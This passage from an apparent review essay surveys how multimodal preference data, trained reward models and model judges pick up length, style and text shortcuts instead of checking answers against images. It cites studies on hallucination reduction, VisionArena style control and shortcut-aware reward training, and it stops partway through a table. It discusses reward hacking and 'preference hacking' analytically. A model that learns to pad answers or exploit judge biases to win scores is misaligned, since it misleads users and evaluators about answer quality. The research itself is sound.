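An example in the appendix of the HA-DPO paper shows how rewriting can create a new style cue. The policy's description of some skiers is 82 words long, and GPT-4's corrected version is 67. After GPT-4 rewrites both, the three hallucinated versions have 83, 90 and 97 words, while the three accurate versions have 38, 40 and 49. The hallucinated versions also describe the mood, with phrases such as "a thirst for adventure", while the accurate ones are plain. A policy could learn from these pairs to write short, plain descriptions without learning to match them to the image. This is one of 2,000 images, and the pairs for the others may be better matched in style.

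In the same example, GPT-4 marks "The slope is covered in snow and there are trees in the background" as a hallucination because the annotations mention neither snow nor trees, but its own correction refers to "a snowy hill". When an annotation is missing, a true background detail can end up only in the worse answer, which teaches the policy to leave such details out. On a sample of 20 evaluation images, GPT-4 classified 88.3% of sentences correctly from the annotations alone, and 95.8% after people added more facts.

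Some methods match only the length. According to *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization* (2025), CLIP-DPO ranks answers by an automatic measure of how well they fit the image and selects pairs of similar length. Answers of similar length can still differ in other cues. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines pairs from VLFeedback, a dataset rated by GPT-4V, and includes only pairs whose answers differ in length by at most 15%. The preferred answers contain 1.48 times as many hedging expressions as the rejected ones. "Appears to be" and its variants occur 381 times in the preferred answers and 206 times in the rejected ones. Some of that hedging may be justified if the details are hard to see, but a policy could copy the phrase without getting better at judging when it applies.

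In a text-only study of mathematics answers, *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) finds that formatting features such as bold text and hash marks easily separate preferred answers from rejected ones, even for a pair of models whose answers are about equally long.

### Fewer errors or fewer objects

A policy can also reduce hallucination by mentioning less. Lee (2026) tested this in *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?* by having the public HA-DPO and RLAIF-V versions of LLaVA-1.5 describe 500 photographs in detail. Object recall is the share of objects in the photographs that the captions mention, counting only the 80 types labeled in the dataset.

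| Model | Words per caption | Types of object per caption | Object recall | Object mentions that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 89.7 | 3.2 | 80.5% | 14.4% |
| HA-DPO | 83.5 | 2.8 | 76.2% | 12.1% |
| RLAIF-V | 93.4 | 2.2 | 68.4% | 3.4% |

RLAIF-V's captions are slightly longer than the original model's but mention one fewer type of object on average, so checking length alone would not reveal this drop.

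Lee then made the original model stop earlier by raising the score of the token that ends an answer until the model's recall matched RLAIF-V's. This cut its share of false mentions from 14.4% to about 7.6% without any training, which is 61% of RLAIF-V's improvement (95% interval, 48% to 74%). Stopping early reproduced 58% of the improvement on a second set of 500 photographs, but only 20% on AMBER, a different test of image descriptions, where RLAIF-V had lost just 1.8 points of coverage.

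RLAIF-V learned something beyond saying less, since its rate of 3.4% is less than half of 7.6%. There is no such evidence for HA-DPO, whose rate at equal recall was 1.5 points higher than the original model's, a difference well within the margin of error.

Stopping too soon does not seem to explain most of the objects missing from RLAIF-V's captions. Lee lowered the score of the end token to make the model continue, but this recovered only 2% of the lost recall. Of the additional object mentions, 94% repeated a type of object that the caption had already named.

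RLAIF-V's scoring method may have contributed. It subtracts a point for each false claim and gives no credit for true ones, so an answer with one false claim out of four scores higher than an equally long answer with two false claims out of twenty. Yu and colleagues also tried scoring by the percentage of false claims, which would reverse that result. With percentage scoring, the policy invented objects in 27.1% of descriptions, compared with 13.3% when they counted errors. They chose the count, but part of its advantage could come from favouring answers with fewer claims.

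Training on these pairs doesn't always reduce coverage. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Multimodal Large Language Models via Noise-Aware Preference Optimization*, ran ordinary DPO on the RLAIF-V data, without the repeated rounds of new answers. On AMBER, the share of descriptions with a hallucination fell from 36.4% to 23.4%, while coverage rose from 51.0% to 52.0%. They then added worse answers that the model had written with either the image or the question hidden, and gave less weight to pairs that looked unreliable. The share with a hallucination fell to 20.7%, and coverage rose to 54.1%.

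Lee suggests building pairs in which both answers cover a similar share of the objects present. *When Prompts Override Vision* (Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that partly does this. It takes a finished description, replaces one sentence, usually a late one, with the start of a claim about an absent object, and lets the model complete the passage. The two answers are identical up to that point. Training on a mixture of these and other pairs cut the share of LLaVA-1.5's captions with an invented object from 53.0% to 12.0%, but the model's accuracy at confirming that an object was present also fell, from 94.9% to 87.4%. For the newer Qwen2-VL, the share of captions with an invented object fell from 37.8% to 23.4%, and accuracy on objects that were present stayed at about 93%. The mixture also included questions about absent objects, which may have made LLaVA-1.5 more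 reluctant to answer "yes".

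## Do judges and people prefer longer answers? Conflicting measurements

Matching the lengths of two answers is useful only if length influences whoever labels them. Two teams measured this directly for GPT-4V soon after it appeared in 2023. One found that it gave higher scores to longer answers, and the other found almost no preference for length. Ordinary users also favour longer answers when they vote, which makes these results harder to interpret.

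### Two results for GPT-4V

*MLLM-as-a-Judge* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark that compares judges with people. It contains 4,414 questions with images, drawn from 14 datasets that cover captions, charts, mathematics, web pages and other material, and about 17,000 answers from six vision-language models. The judges scored single answers from 1 to 5, chose between two answers with ties allowed, and ranked several answers. Six of the paper's authors supplied the human labels. GPT-4V's scores correlated with the human scores at 0.49, and those of Google's Gemini at 0.30. On pairs without ties, GPT-4V made the same choice as people 77% of the time and Gemini 62%.

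Both the annotators and the judges were told to ignore length, but GPT-4V and Gemini still gave higher scores to longer answers. This alone doesn't establish a bias, because the longer answers may have been better. Testing that would require checking whether human scores rose just as steeply with length, and the paper's discussion of length bias gives no such figure for the annotators. GPT-4V also slightly favoured its own answers, which would look like a preference for length if those answers were among the longer ones.

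Chen and colleagues therefore ran a second test, in which they lengthened answers "without changing their original intent" and had GPT-4V and Gemini score them again. The average score rose by 0.6 points with GPT-4V and by 0.75 with Gemini. These are large gains on a five-point scale, especially for Gemini, which scored most answers about 4 in the main experiment and seldom gave 1 or 2.

The test used GPT-4 without vision, but the paper does not make clear whether this text-only model lengthened the answers or scored them. It more likely lengthened them, since the higher scores came from GPT-4V and Gemini. If so, it wrote the extra text without seeing the image, and the judges raised the scores even though anything it added about the image either repeated the original answer or was a guess.

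Ge, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *MLLM-Bench*, reached the opposite conclusion, calling GPT-4V's preference for longer answers "negligible". Their benchmark has 420 questions, and volunteers wrote one to three criteria for each. For a question about the height of a woman standing between two basketball players, one criterion is that the estimate should fall between 165 and 175 cm. GPT-4V saw the image, the question, the criteria and two answers, one of which always came from the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5. Ge and colleagues plotted how often GPT-4V chose the longer answer against the difference in length, but they give no coefficient or margin of error, so there could still be a small preference.

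### How one judge can produce both results

Suppose a judge gives every longer answer a fixed bonus of 0.5 in log-odds, on top of whatever the answer deserves. (The log-odds of a probability p are log(p / (1 − p)), so 0 means 50%.) Suppose also that in one collection of pairs the longer answer deserves an advantage of 0.5, in a second the two answers are equally good, and in a third the longer answer deserves a disadvantage of 0.5. The pairwise formula then gives these invented results for how often the longer answer wins:

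| The longer answer is | Judge with the bonus | People who ignore length | People with the same bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| better | 73% | 62% | 73% |
| equally good | 62% | 50% | 62% |
| worse | 50% | 38% | 50% |

The judge is the same in every row, yet its choices suggest a strong preference for length in the top row and none in the bottom row. The correlation between a judge's choices and answer length therefore reflects both the judge's bias and the quality of the longer answers. An unbiased judge would produce the flat result in MLLM-Bench if length and quality were unrelated, but so would a judge biased toward length if the longer answers tended to be worse.

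Artificial lengthening tries to measure the middle row, where quality is constant, but it works only if the rewriting leaves quality unchanged, which is hard to ensure. In the text-only tests by Hu and colleagues, the judge rewarded added information rather than added length. Chen and colleagues describe their own change as an increase in "semantic length", which suggests that the new versions had more content as well as more words. The gains of 0.6 and 0.75 points might therefore be a reward for explanation or apparent detail. That would still be a concern for visual fidelity, but a length penalty would be a poor remedy because word count would not be what was rewarded.

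Each row compares the judge with people, and the result depends on which people are used. In every row, this judge chooses the longer answer 11 or 12 percentage points more often than people who ignore length, but about as often as people who share its bonus for longer answers.

The two GPT-4V studies also used different judging prompts. The scoring prompt in MLLM-as-a-Judge lists "comprehensiveness" and "the granularity of the responses" as considerations alongside accuracy, then includes an instruction to disregard length. A judge could follow both instructions and still give a higher score to an answer with more content. The MLLM-Bench prompt mentions only the quality of the answer and its fit with the image, and the criteria specify what to look for. If a criterion gives the right height as 165 to 175 cm, adding a paragraph of reasoning to an answer of "3 feet" doesn't bring it closer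 to meeting that criterion.

The criteria made GPT-4V a better judge, raising its agreement with the majority of four human evaluators from 82.8% to 88.0%. But Ge and colleagues did not report the length analysis both with and without the criteria, so we can only guess whether the criteria also reduced a length bias.

The judging format may also matter. A longer answer may seem more complete when the judge scores it alone, whereas in a pair the judge can see that the shorter answer makes the same point. No experiment in either paper separates this effect from the others.

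### Agreement with people at every length

Ko, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *FLEX-Judge*, used the third kind of measurement. They trained two judges of about seven billion parameters each on only 1,000 examples of written reasoning about text answers, with no images. They then plotted the judges' choices against answer length, alongside the human choices, for the pairs without ties from MLLM-as-a-Judge. They report that both judges followed the human pattern and did not systematically prefer long answers, but they give no number for how closely the two patterns match.

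Their judges' prompt has the same tension as the earlier one. It lists "level of detail" among the criteria but then asks the judge to avoid "order, length, style or other bias".

A judge can match people's overall preference for longer answers without making the same choices. Suppose people choose the longer answer in 60 of 100 pairs. A judge could also choose the longer answer 60 times but disagree with people on 40 pairs, choosing the longer answer in 20 of them and the shorter in the other 20, and the plot would show no difference. The FLEX judges agreed with people on about 65% of the pairs without ties, so they disagreed on about a third. These disagreements seem fairly balanced with respect to length, but the plot can't show whether the judges assessed the images correctly.

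The human labels also come from annotators who were told to ignore length. Agreement with those labels is good evidence against length bias only if the annotators succeeded, since a judge could otherwise agree with them by sharing their bias.

A more serious problem with using agreement on these pairs as evidence of visual judgement is that most of the human choices can apparently be predicted from the text. In another experiment, on about a tenth of their data, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4V the question and the answers but neither the image nor a description of it. It still agreed with people on 86.8% of the pairs without ties. With a detailed description in place of the image, it agreed on 87.8%. Some of this agreement is legitimate, since a judge can spot faulty arithmetic or an irrelevant answer without a picture. Length could be another clue, though the experiment doesn't identify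 which clues GPT-4V used.

GPT-4V's results as a judge have also varied between runs. Ko and colleagues point out that its results on the benchmark dropped when Xiong and colleagues ran it again later. Its correlation with human scores fell from 0.49 to 0.42, and its agreement with humans on pairs without ties fell from 77% to 72%. OpenAI can change the model behind a name, so two studies of GPT-4V may not have tested exactly the same judge.

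### What users vote for

*VisionArena* (Chou, Dunlap and colleagues, 2024) collected votes from people who had no instructions about length. On the website Chatbot Arena, users upload an image, ask whatever they like and see answers from two anonymous models. They then vote for one answer, call it a tie or mark both as bad. The dataset includes 30,000 of these comparisons across 17 models, made by about 14,000 users between February and September 2024.

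A leaderboard normally uses the votes to estimate one strength for each model, with the Bradley–Terry formula that reward models also use. Style control adds terms for the visible differences between the two answers:

log-odds that A beats B = (strength of A − strength of B) + c₁ × (difference in length) + c₂ × (difference in bold text) + …

This is a logistic regression. Fitting it means finding the strengths and the coefficients c₁, c₂ and so on that together make the actual votes as probable as possible. A positive length coefficient means that the longer answer wins more often than the two models' strengths would predict. Chou and colleagues included length, three kinds of formatting, and the number of named entities (names such as those of people, places and organisations) as a measure of how specific an answer is. They normalised the differences, so one unit of length difference is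 not a fixed number of words.

| Type of question | Length | Bold text | Lists | Named entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 0.27 | 0.05 | −0.02 | 0.13 |
| Captioning | 0.46 | 0.07 | −0.04 | 0.09 |
| Creative writing | 0.36 | −0.04 | −0.03 | 0.12 |
| Humour | 0.30 | 0.03 | −0.08 | 0.12 |
| Reading text in the image | 0.25 | 0.05 | −0.02 | 0.14 |
| Coding | 0.20 | −0.05 | −0.04 | 0.12 |
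| Diagrams | 0.20 | 0.07 | −0.01 | 0.15 |
| Homework | 0.19 | 0.03 | −0.03 | 0.08 |
| Identifying objects, places or people | 0.17 | 0.16 | −0.07 | 0.25 |

When two models are equally strong and everything else is the same, a normalised length difference of 1 gives the longer answer a 57% chance of winning overall and a 61% chance in captioning. Formatting has little effect. Headings, which the table leaves out, have coefficients between −0.04 and 0. The result for lists is surprising because Bharadwaj and colleagues found a strong preference for them in text-only tests. However, those tests deliberately exaggerated the formatting, while the regression uses lists that models wrote without such manipulation.

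The preference for length is strongest in captioning, where a longer answer has the most room for invented detail. Chou and colleagues suggest that most models now describe the main contents of a picture adequately, so users choose between them on style. As evidence, they note that users marked both answers as bad in only 11% of captioning comparisons, compared with 31% for homework. Users may also prefer longer captions because they often describe more of the picture. Controlling for the number of named entities accounts for this only slightly, because a phrase like "a dog asleep under the table" adds a detail without naming anything.

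The preference doesn't seem to come from voters' inexperience. Chou and colleagues had doctoral students vote on some of the same comparisons. On 100 of them, users agreed with these experts 72% of the time, leaving out ties, and the experts agreed with one another 77% of the time. Because the experts voted for the answers they preferred, this agreement is evidence that the votes record preference, but it doesn't show that either group checked the details.

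### What style control changes

Suppose model A wins 55% of its captioning votes against model B, but its captions are longer by one normalised unit and have more bold text by half a unit. A win rate of 55% is 0.20 in log-odds. With the captioning coefficients from the table,

0.20 = difference in strength + 0.46 × 1 + 0.07 × 0.5

so the difference in strength is 0.20 − 0.46 − 0.035, or about −0.30. If the two models wrote captions of the same length and format, A would be expected to win only about 43% of the votes. B therefore moves above A on the leaderboard, although not a single vote has changed.

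Something similar happened to real models. InternVL2, the highest-rated open model before the adjustment, and Reka Flash fell in most categories, while Claude 3 Haiku rose. On a set of 500 questions from the same project, the 26-billion-parameter InternVL2 averaged 515 tokens per answer, compared with 155 for Claude 3 Haiku. Chou and colleagues suggest that some developers may train models to write long or attractively formatted answers to win votes, which they call "preference hacking". They add that this isn't necessarily bad, since users may like such answers, but that a ranking of ability should account for it.

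The adjustment can also go too far. The regression gives each model its own strength, so the length coefficient depends on how the difference in length varies across comparisons between the same models. If A wins more often when its answer is unusually long, the coefficient goes up whether users liked the extra words or the extra facts, and the regression can't separate the two effects. Suppose half of the 0.46 in the example came from correct, useful details. Giving that half back to A would raise its expected win rate from 43% to 48%.

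A preference of this size matters mostly in close contests. The same 500 questions serve as an automatic benchmark, with GPT-4o as the judge. Its prompt includes instructions to write its own answer first, correct any mistakes it finds and value answers that are "not verbose or excessive". The smallest InternVL2 in the comparison averaged 421 tokens and came last of 16 models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 262 and came fourth. The judge's ranking correlated at 0.97 with the ranking from human votes, despite the instruction to prefer concise answers. A high correlation between rankings is a poor test for length bias, because a judge can reproduce the human ranking without sharing people's preference for longer answers when models differ this much in ability.

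### What style control leaves out

The regression has no term for whether an answer is true of the image. Suppose A and B both describe a harbour in 40 words of plain text, and A mentions a lighthouse that isn't there. If the user doesn't notice and votes for A because the scene sounds more vivid, style control has nothing to correct, since the two answers have the same length and formatting, and the vote counts towards A's strength. B gets the credit only if the user notices the error and votes for B.

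Chou and colleagues state that their leaderboard measures human preference, not factual accuracy, although users may take accuracy into account. The specificity measure doesn't capture accuracy either, because it counts names whether or not they are right. It would count the unsupported "George Bush Intercontinental Airport" in LLaVA-RLHF's answer.

Measuring how much length can make up for an error would require labeling the errors separately and adding them to the regression as another difference between the answers. The ratio of the two coefficients would then show how much longer a caption has to be before users forgive one false claim. This figure can't be calculated from votes alone or from the three length tests of model judges.

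## Text shortcuts inside trained multimodal reward models

GPT-4V still made the same choice as people on most of Chen and colleagues' pairs when the image was hidden. It was working from a prompt, so any text cues it used came from its general training. A reward model learns from preference pairs, so it can also pick up cues peculiar to one dataset. *The Devil Is in the Details* measures how heavily trained reward models rely on such cues and proposes a training rule that reduces the reliance. Its results concern text cues in general, including length, which other projects have tried to control specifically.

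### Scoring answers without the image

The researchers used three datasets of preference pairs about images, each with a different source of labels. In VLFeedback (79,258 training questions), GPT-4V rated four answers to each question. In POVID (16,336), the worse answer is a standard answer with hallucinations inserted. RLHF-V (5,265) contains human corrections like those Yu and colleagues collected.

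They built the reward models from InternVL2-8B, an open vision-language model with eight billion parameters. For each dataset, they also trained a text-only reward model from the same starting weights, using the same pairs without the images. Its accuracy shows how well the question and the two answers predict the label by themselves.

The table gives accuracy on held-out pairs from the same dataset, in percent:

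| Images in training | Images in testing | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 87.1 | 100.0 | 87.0 |
| No | No | 85.4 | 99.5 | 85.5 |
| Yes | No | 82.5 | 98.8 | 84.3 |

Training and testing without images lowers scores by only 1.2 points on average. The bottom row shows the ordinary reward model, which was trained with images and lost just 2.8 points when tested without them. A high score on these test sets is therefore poor evidence that a reward model checks answers against the image.

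The RLHF-V result is surprising because its better answers are corrected copies of the worse ones, so the two should be similar in style. Always choosing the longer answer would be right for 67.8% of the training pairs, so a text-only accuracy of 85.5% requires other cues. Some of these may be legitimate, since a model's typical mistakes can look implausible even without the photograph.

### Moving to another dataset

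A cue that works in one dataset may fail in another. The researchers tested each ordinary reward model on all three:

| Trained on | Tested on VLFeedback | Tested on POVID | Tested on RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback | 87.1% | 89.5% | 69.0% |
| POVID | 60.0% | 100.0% | 47.8% |
| RLHF-V | 67.5% | 75.0% | 87.0% |

Average accuracy falls from 91.4% on the dataset a model was trained on to 68.1% on the other two. The model trained on POVID makes no mistakes on POVID test pairs but scores slightly below chance on RLHF-V. The amount of training data explains little of this drop. A model trained on only 3,000 VLFeedback questions averaged 78.8% on the other two datasets, compared with 79.3% for one trained on the full set.

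Text cues may not explain the drop, because the datasets also differ in their questions and in what counts as a better answer. The researchers therefore split the unfamiliar test pairs by whether the text-only model judged them correctly. When both models are trained on dataset A and tested on dataset B, the shortcut-failure degradation is the ordinary model's accuracy on the pairs in B that the text-only model gets right, minus its accuracy on the pairs the text-only model gets wrong.

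In an invented example with 400 test pairs, the text-only model gets 240 right. The ordinary model gets 204 of those 240 right (85%) and 72 of the other 160 (45%). Its overall accuracy is 69%, and the degradation is the difference between 85% and 45%, or 40 points. The real degradation ranged from 14.2 to 57.5 points across the six combinations of datasets, with an average of 39.5.

Some of that gap may exist because the second group is harder. Both models would tend to misjudge mislabeled or closely matched pairs, whether or not they used the same text cue. However, the gap shrank in all six combinations when the researchers changed how the ordinary model learned (described below), which would be hard to explain if difficulty were the only cause.

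### Cues other than length

A reward model that relied on length alone would learn different preferences from different datasets. The better answer is the longer one in 67.8% of RLHF-V's training pairs and 59.8% of VLFeedback's, but only 31.5% of POVID's. To find out how much of the text-only models' success came from length, the researchers removed test pairs until neither the better nor the worse answers tended to be longer. Accuracy on the familiar datasets fell only slightly, so most of the models' success there must have come from other features of the text.

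The researchers found one such feature in POVID. Inserting a hallucination often adds irrelevant description, so a reward model can learn to treat such description as a sign of the worse answer. Suppose the question is about the colour of an umbrella, the better answer is "It is blue", and the worse answer is "It is red, and a small dog is sitting beside it". A model that learns to penalise the extra clause gets this pair right without using the image. It could then rank "It is red" above "It is blue, and the handle is wooden". The researchers ran a similar test on a real example, making small changes to both answers, and neither the ordinary model nor the text-only model scored the correct answer higher.

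This cue works against extra detail, so a reward model can rely on text shortcuts without favoring long answers. Adding a length penalty to such a model would make the problem worse.

Models may learn these cues because text is easier to use than fine image detail. The researchers tested this by letting the model divide each image into more sub-images. Accuracy on unfamiliar data generally improved, except for the model trained on VLFeedback, but going from 6 to 12 sub-images hardly reduced the shortcut-failure degradation.

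Training pairs about images help reward models detect hallucinations. *BaseReward* compares reward models that were each trained on a single dataset. The four trained on text-only datasets had accuracies between 57.6% and 62.6% on the hallucination questions in VL-RewardBench, while the one trained on RLAIF-V's image pairs reached 92.4%. The comparison doesn't include a test with the images removed, so some of the improvement could come from learning what hallucinated text looks like.

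### Shortcut-aware training

The researchers doubt that anyone could clean these cues out of a dataset by hand, since many are invisible to people. Their method keeps all the pairs but gives less weight to those that text alone can solve. It trains the ordinary model and the text-only model side by side. For each pair, let L be the ordinary model's pairwise loss and Lₜ the text-only model's. The weight, which they call the shortcut-failure coefficient, is

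w = Lₜ / (L + Lₜ)

and the ordinary model trains on w × L instead of L. Each update treats w as a fixed number, so the model can't reduce its loss by manipulating the weight. After training, developers discard the text-only model, and scoring an answer costs no more than before.

The following example uses invented scores. A photograph shows a yellow fire hydrant. The better answer is "The hydrant is yellow" and the worse one is "The hydrant is red".

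1. The text-only model scores "red" 1.5 points higher, because most hydrants in its training data are red. It gives the correct label a probability of σ(−1.5), or 18%, and its loss is −log 0.18 ≈ 1.70.
2. The ordinary model has started to use the image and scores "yellow" 0.5 points higher. It gives the correct label a probability of 62%, and its loss is 0.47.
3. The weight is 1.70 / (0.47 + 1.70) ≈ 0.78, so the pair contributes 0.78 × 0.47 ≈ 0.37 to the ordinary model's loss.

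In a second pair, an irrelevant clause reveals which answer is worse. The text-only model scores the better answer 3 points higher, so its loss is only 0.049. If the ordinary model again has a loss of 0.47, the weight is 0.049 / (0.47 + 0.049) ≈ 0.09. Ordinary training would have treated the two pairs alike, but with the new weights the hydrant pair has more than eight times as much influence on the update.

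The paper's appendix derives an approximate relation between the weight w and how much information the image adds to the text. Some uncertainty remains after reading the text, and ρ is the share of it that the image removes. Once both models have learned as much as they can, w ≈ 1 / (2 − ρ), which is 0.5 if the image adds nothing and 1 if it removes all the remaining uncertainty.

The rule has trouble with mislabelled pairs, because text can't predict a wrong label either. If both models favour the other answer by 1.5 points, the weight is 0.5, over five times the easy pair's weight. Label errors could therefore gain influence over training relative to pairs with an obvious text cue.

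Average accuracy on unfamiliar datasets still rose from 68.1% to 78.5%. Accuracy on the familiar datasets fell slightly, from 91.4% to 90.2%, which makes sense because the text cues do predict the labels there. The method also improved smaller versions of InternVL2, by 6.4 points with two billion parameters and 6.8 points with four billion.

The researchers then used the reward models for best-of-N selection. InternVL2-8B wrote 64 answers to each question, and GPT-4o judged the answer that the reward model scored highest. MM-Vet covers abilities such as recognition and reading text, and MMHal-V is a version of MMHal-Bench in which the judge also sees the image.

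| Reward model | MM-Vet | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.4 | 73.3 | 3.26 |
| VLFeedback, ordinary | 49.0 | 80.5 | 3.70 |
| VLFeedback, shortcut-aware | 50.2 | 84.7 | 3.74 |
| POVID, ordinary | 46.7 | 69.6 | 3.43 |
| POVID, shortcut-aware | 47.3 | 73.8 | 3.71 |
| RLHF-V, ordinary | 39.9 | 73.1 | 3.55 |
| RLHF-V, shortcut-aware | 44.5 | 79.6 | 3.61 |

Selecting answers with an ordinary reward model sometimes made results worse. The RLHF-V model lowered the MM-Vet score by 3.5 points, and the POVID model lowered the LLaVA-Bench score by 3.7. All the shortcut-aware models did better than no selection on every test.

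The benefit for visual fidelity is less clear. On MMHal-V, the test closest to measuring visual fidelity, the shortcut-aware rule added 0.28 points for POVID but only 0.04 and 0.06 for the other two datasets. The larger gains on LLaVA-Bench depend on GPT-4o's ratings of answer quality, and the comparison doesn't include the lengths of the selected answers.

### Scoring every token

Fu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) argue in *TLDR* that a single score for a whole answer can rise with the answer's length even if it contains hallucinations. They give this as part of their motivation but don't measure it. Their reward model estimates the probability that each token is correct, and an answer passes only if every token reaches 50%.

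To get labels for individual tokens, they had Llama-3.1-70B, a text-only language model, make small changes to correct answers and captions, such as changing the number of ducks from one to four, and then marked the altered tokens as wrong. The data include about 1.2 million altered short answers and 650,000 altered captions, with eight types of change to the captions. For comparison, they trained a second model with the same design on the same data, but with a single label for each answer.

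With PaliGemma-3B, a vision-language model with three billion parameters, scoring every token raised the accuracy of the verdict on the whole answer from 81.1% to 83.1%. With the larger Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, it rose from 86.7% to 88.2%. The effect varied greatly with the type of error, as these results for PaliGemma show:

| Type of change | One score per answer | Score for every token |
|---|---|---|
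| Identity of an object | 73.2% | 90.6% |
| Number of objects | 71.0% | 73.9% |
| Small objects | 79.0% | 75.0% |
| Spatial relationship | 74.1% | 60.2% |

Fu and colleagues suspect that the rule for combining the token scores explains the losses, since one token can fail the entire answer. The same rule could also penalize long answers. If the model wrongly flags one correct token in a thousand, independently of the others, an accurate 20-token answer fails 2% of the time and an accurate 200-token answer fails 18%.

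Other ways of combining the scores have the opposite weakness. In the paper's example description of a highway, the model flags 15 of 208 tokens (7%), which fall in 6 of the 10 sentences (60%). Adding ten correct sentences of similar length would halve both percentages without fixing any errors. Rewarding a low percentage of bad tokens would therefore encourage the policy to pad its answers.

The main ablation varied which parts of the model were trained. Training only the language decoder gave 79.4% accuracy, and training the projector as well raised it to 83.1%. Accuracy on counting rose from 68.1% to 73.9%, and on spatial relationships from 51.8% to 60.2%. Training only the projector left the model close to chance, at 52.5%. Fu and colleagues conclude that adjusting the projector helps the model use the image, and the gains on counting and spatial relationships support this.

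These results don't measure the effect of length, because an altered caption is about as long as the original. They also don't rule out text cues. One type of change adds a negation, such as saying that a soldier "has no sword in hand". People rarely mention an absent sword in a caption, so a scorer might recognise the altered version without the photograph. Both models did well on this type, at 87.3% and 90.0%, but the comparison has no text-only model to show how often the wording alone is enough to identify the altered caption.

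Locating errors can help a model correct captions even if it hardly improves the overall verdict. The token-level model flagged 25 of GPT-4V's captions for 800 images. When told which words were suspect, GPT-4V revised 21 of the flagged captions, and human annotators judged 12 better and 2 worse. When told only that a caption contained an error, it revised 15, with 2 better and 2 worse.

### Controls aimed at length

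Developers can try to keep the preference for length out of the reward model by changing the score, the network or the training pairs, instead of penalizing the policy for each token, as in LLaVA-RLHF.

*BaseReward* tests length normalisation, which divides each answer's score by log(length + 1) before calculating the pairwise loss. This did not improve accuracy on the benchmarks, so the final model doesn't use it. The experiment measures overall accuracy, not whether normalisation reduces the model's preference for longer answers. If the better answers in a benchmark tend to be longer, normalisation could lower accuracy even if it reduced that preference.

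One weakness of the formula itself is that when two answers have the same negative raw score, it favours the longer one. If a 20-word answer and a 200-word answer both have a raw score of 4, dividing by log 21 and log 201 gives 1.31 and 0.75, so the short answer scores higher. If both raw scores are −4, the results are −1.31 and −0.75, so the long answer scores higher. The network can also learn to cancel the division by giving longer answers larger raw scores.

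*ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), a text-only method, instead changes the network. It gives the reward model two outputs, one for quality and one for length, and applies the pairwise loss to their sum. One extra loss term rewards a high correlation between the length output and the token count, and penalises any correlation between the quality output and that count. Another keeps the two outputs from relying on the same internal features. The policy then trains on the quality output alone. On test pairs, this output's correlation with length was −0.03, and its accuracy was 69.2%, compared with 70.1% for an ordinary reward model. When the better answer was the shorter one, accuracy rose from 39.3% to 45.4%, but it was still 82.4% when the better answer was longer. This gap may remain because the correlation is measured across answers to many different questions, so it can be close to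 zero while the score still favours the longer of two answers to the same question. The experiments in *ODIN* use no images, so they don't show whether the method would work for a multimodal reward model. The method also needs a cue that a program can count, and irrelevant description of the kind found in POVID would be much harder to count than tokens.

In *InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward*, Zang, Dong and colleagues (2025) removed training pairs in which the better answer was much longer than the worse one, but they don't give the cut-off. The filter doesn't apply when the better answer is the shorter one. If the better answer were longer in 60 of 100 pairs and shorter in 40, removing 20 of the 60 would leave an even split. Smaller differences in length and all other text cues remain.

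The filtered reward model was still sensitive to style. On RM-Bench, a text-only benchmark, it chose the better answer 87.5% of the time when that answer had the more attractive style, 71.3% when the two styles matched, and 47.4% when the worse answer had the more attractive style. These figures don't separate the effect of length from that of formatting.

Zang and colleagues then used PPO to train a policy on the reward model's scores, and repeated the process with a reward model trained without the filter. The first results column gives the average answer length on WildVision, a set of questions from real users. Model judges scored the answers on all four benchmarks.

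| Reward model | Tokens per answer | WildVision | MIA-Bench | MM-MT | MM-Vet v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered pairs | 274 | 74.6 | 84.0 | 5.70 | 54.8 |
| Unfiltered pairs | 361 | 76.2 | 87.0 | 5.86 | 56.6 |
| Filtered pairs, best of four answers | 283 | 77.7 | 87.3 | 6.03 | 56.3 |

Without the filter, answers were 32% longer and every score was higher. Zang and colleagues attribute the higher scores to the judges, which tend to favour longer answers even when the extra detail is unnecessary, and weren't instructed to penalise length on these benchmarks. They kept the filter because they cared more about users' experience than about the scores. Their explanation for the scores is plausible, but they didn't ask people to compare the two policies, and none of the four benchmarks isolates hallucination, so the extra 87 tokens could have contained padding, useful information or invented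 detail.

This is the clearest evidence in this group of studies that length in the preference pairs carries over to a trained policy's answers about images. It also shows that scores can rise for reasons other than length. Selecting the best of four answers with the filtered reward model added only 9 tokens but beat the unfiltered policy on three of the four benchmarks. Zang and colleagues attribute this improvement to better answers, but the reward model and the judges could also be biased toward the same style, which token counts wouldn't show.

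## Judges that choose the more informative answer over the correct one

Trained reward models lost little accuracy on familiar data when researchers removed the images. In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) found much the same with prompted judges. They trace the problem to informativeness, which they define as how far an answer goes beyond a minimal reply "by adding explanations, facts, context, or examples". The judges they tested tended to choose the more informative answer even when the image contradicted it.

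### The name of the park

One question in the study asks for the name of a park in a photograph. Answer A says the name isn't visible. Answer B gives a name and says it is inscribed on the bench, but the photograph shows no such inscription. People preferred A, but the judge chose B.

Zou and colleagues then asked the same model the question directly. It replied that the image contained no sign of the park's name, so it could read the photograph well enough to reject B. *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) calls this response-anchored judgment, in which the judge relies on what the answer claims even though it sees the image correctly when asked directly. Zou and colleagues print several more cases but don't count them, so we can't tell what share of the judges' mistakes arise this way.

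### Accuracy with and without the image

The image reliance score measures how much a judge gains from having the picture:

image reliance score = accuracy with the image − accuracy without the image

Accuracy here means the share of pairs on which the judge picks the answer people preferred. Zou and colleagues used 7,756 pairs from Chen and colleagues' MLLM-as-a-Judge benchmark and 1,247 from VL-RewardBench.

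| Judge | MLLM-as-a-Judge, with image | Without image | VL-RewardBench, with image | Without image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.5% | 65.5% | 61.1% | 57.9% |
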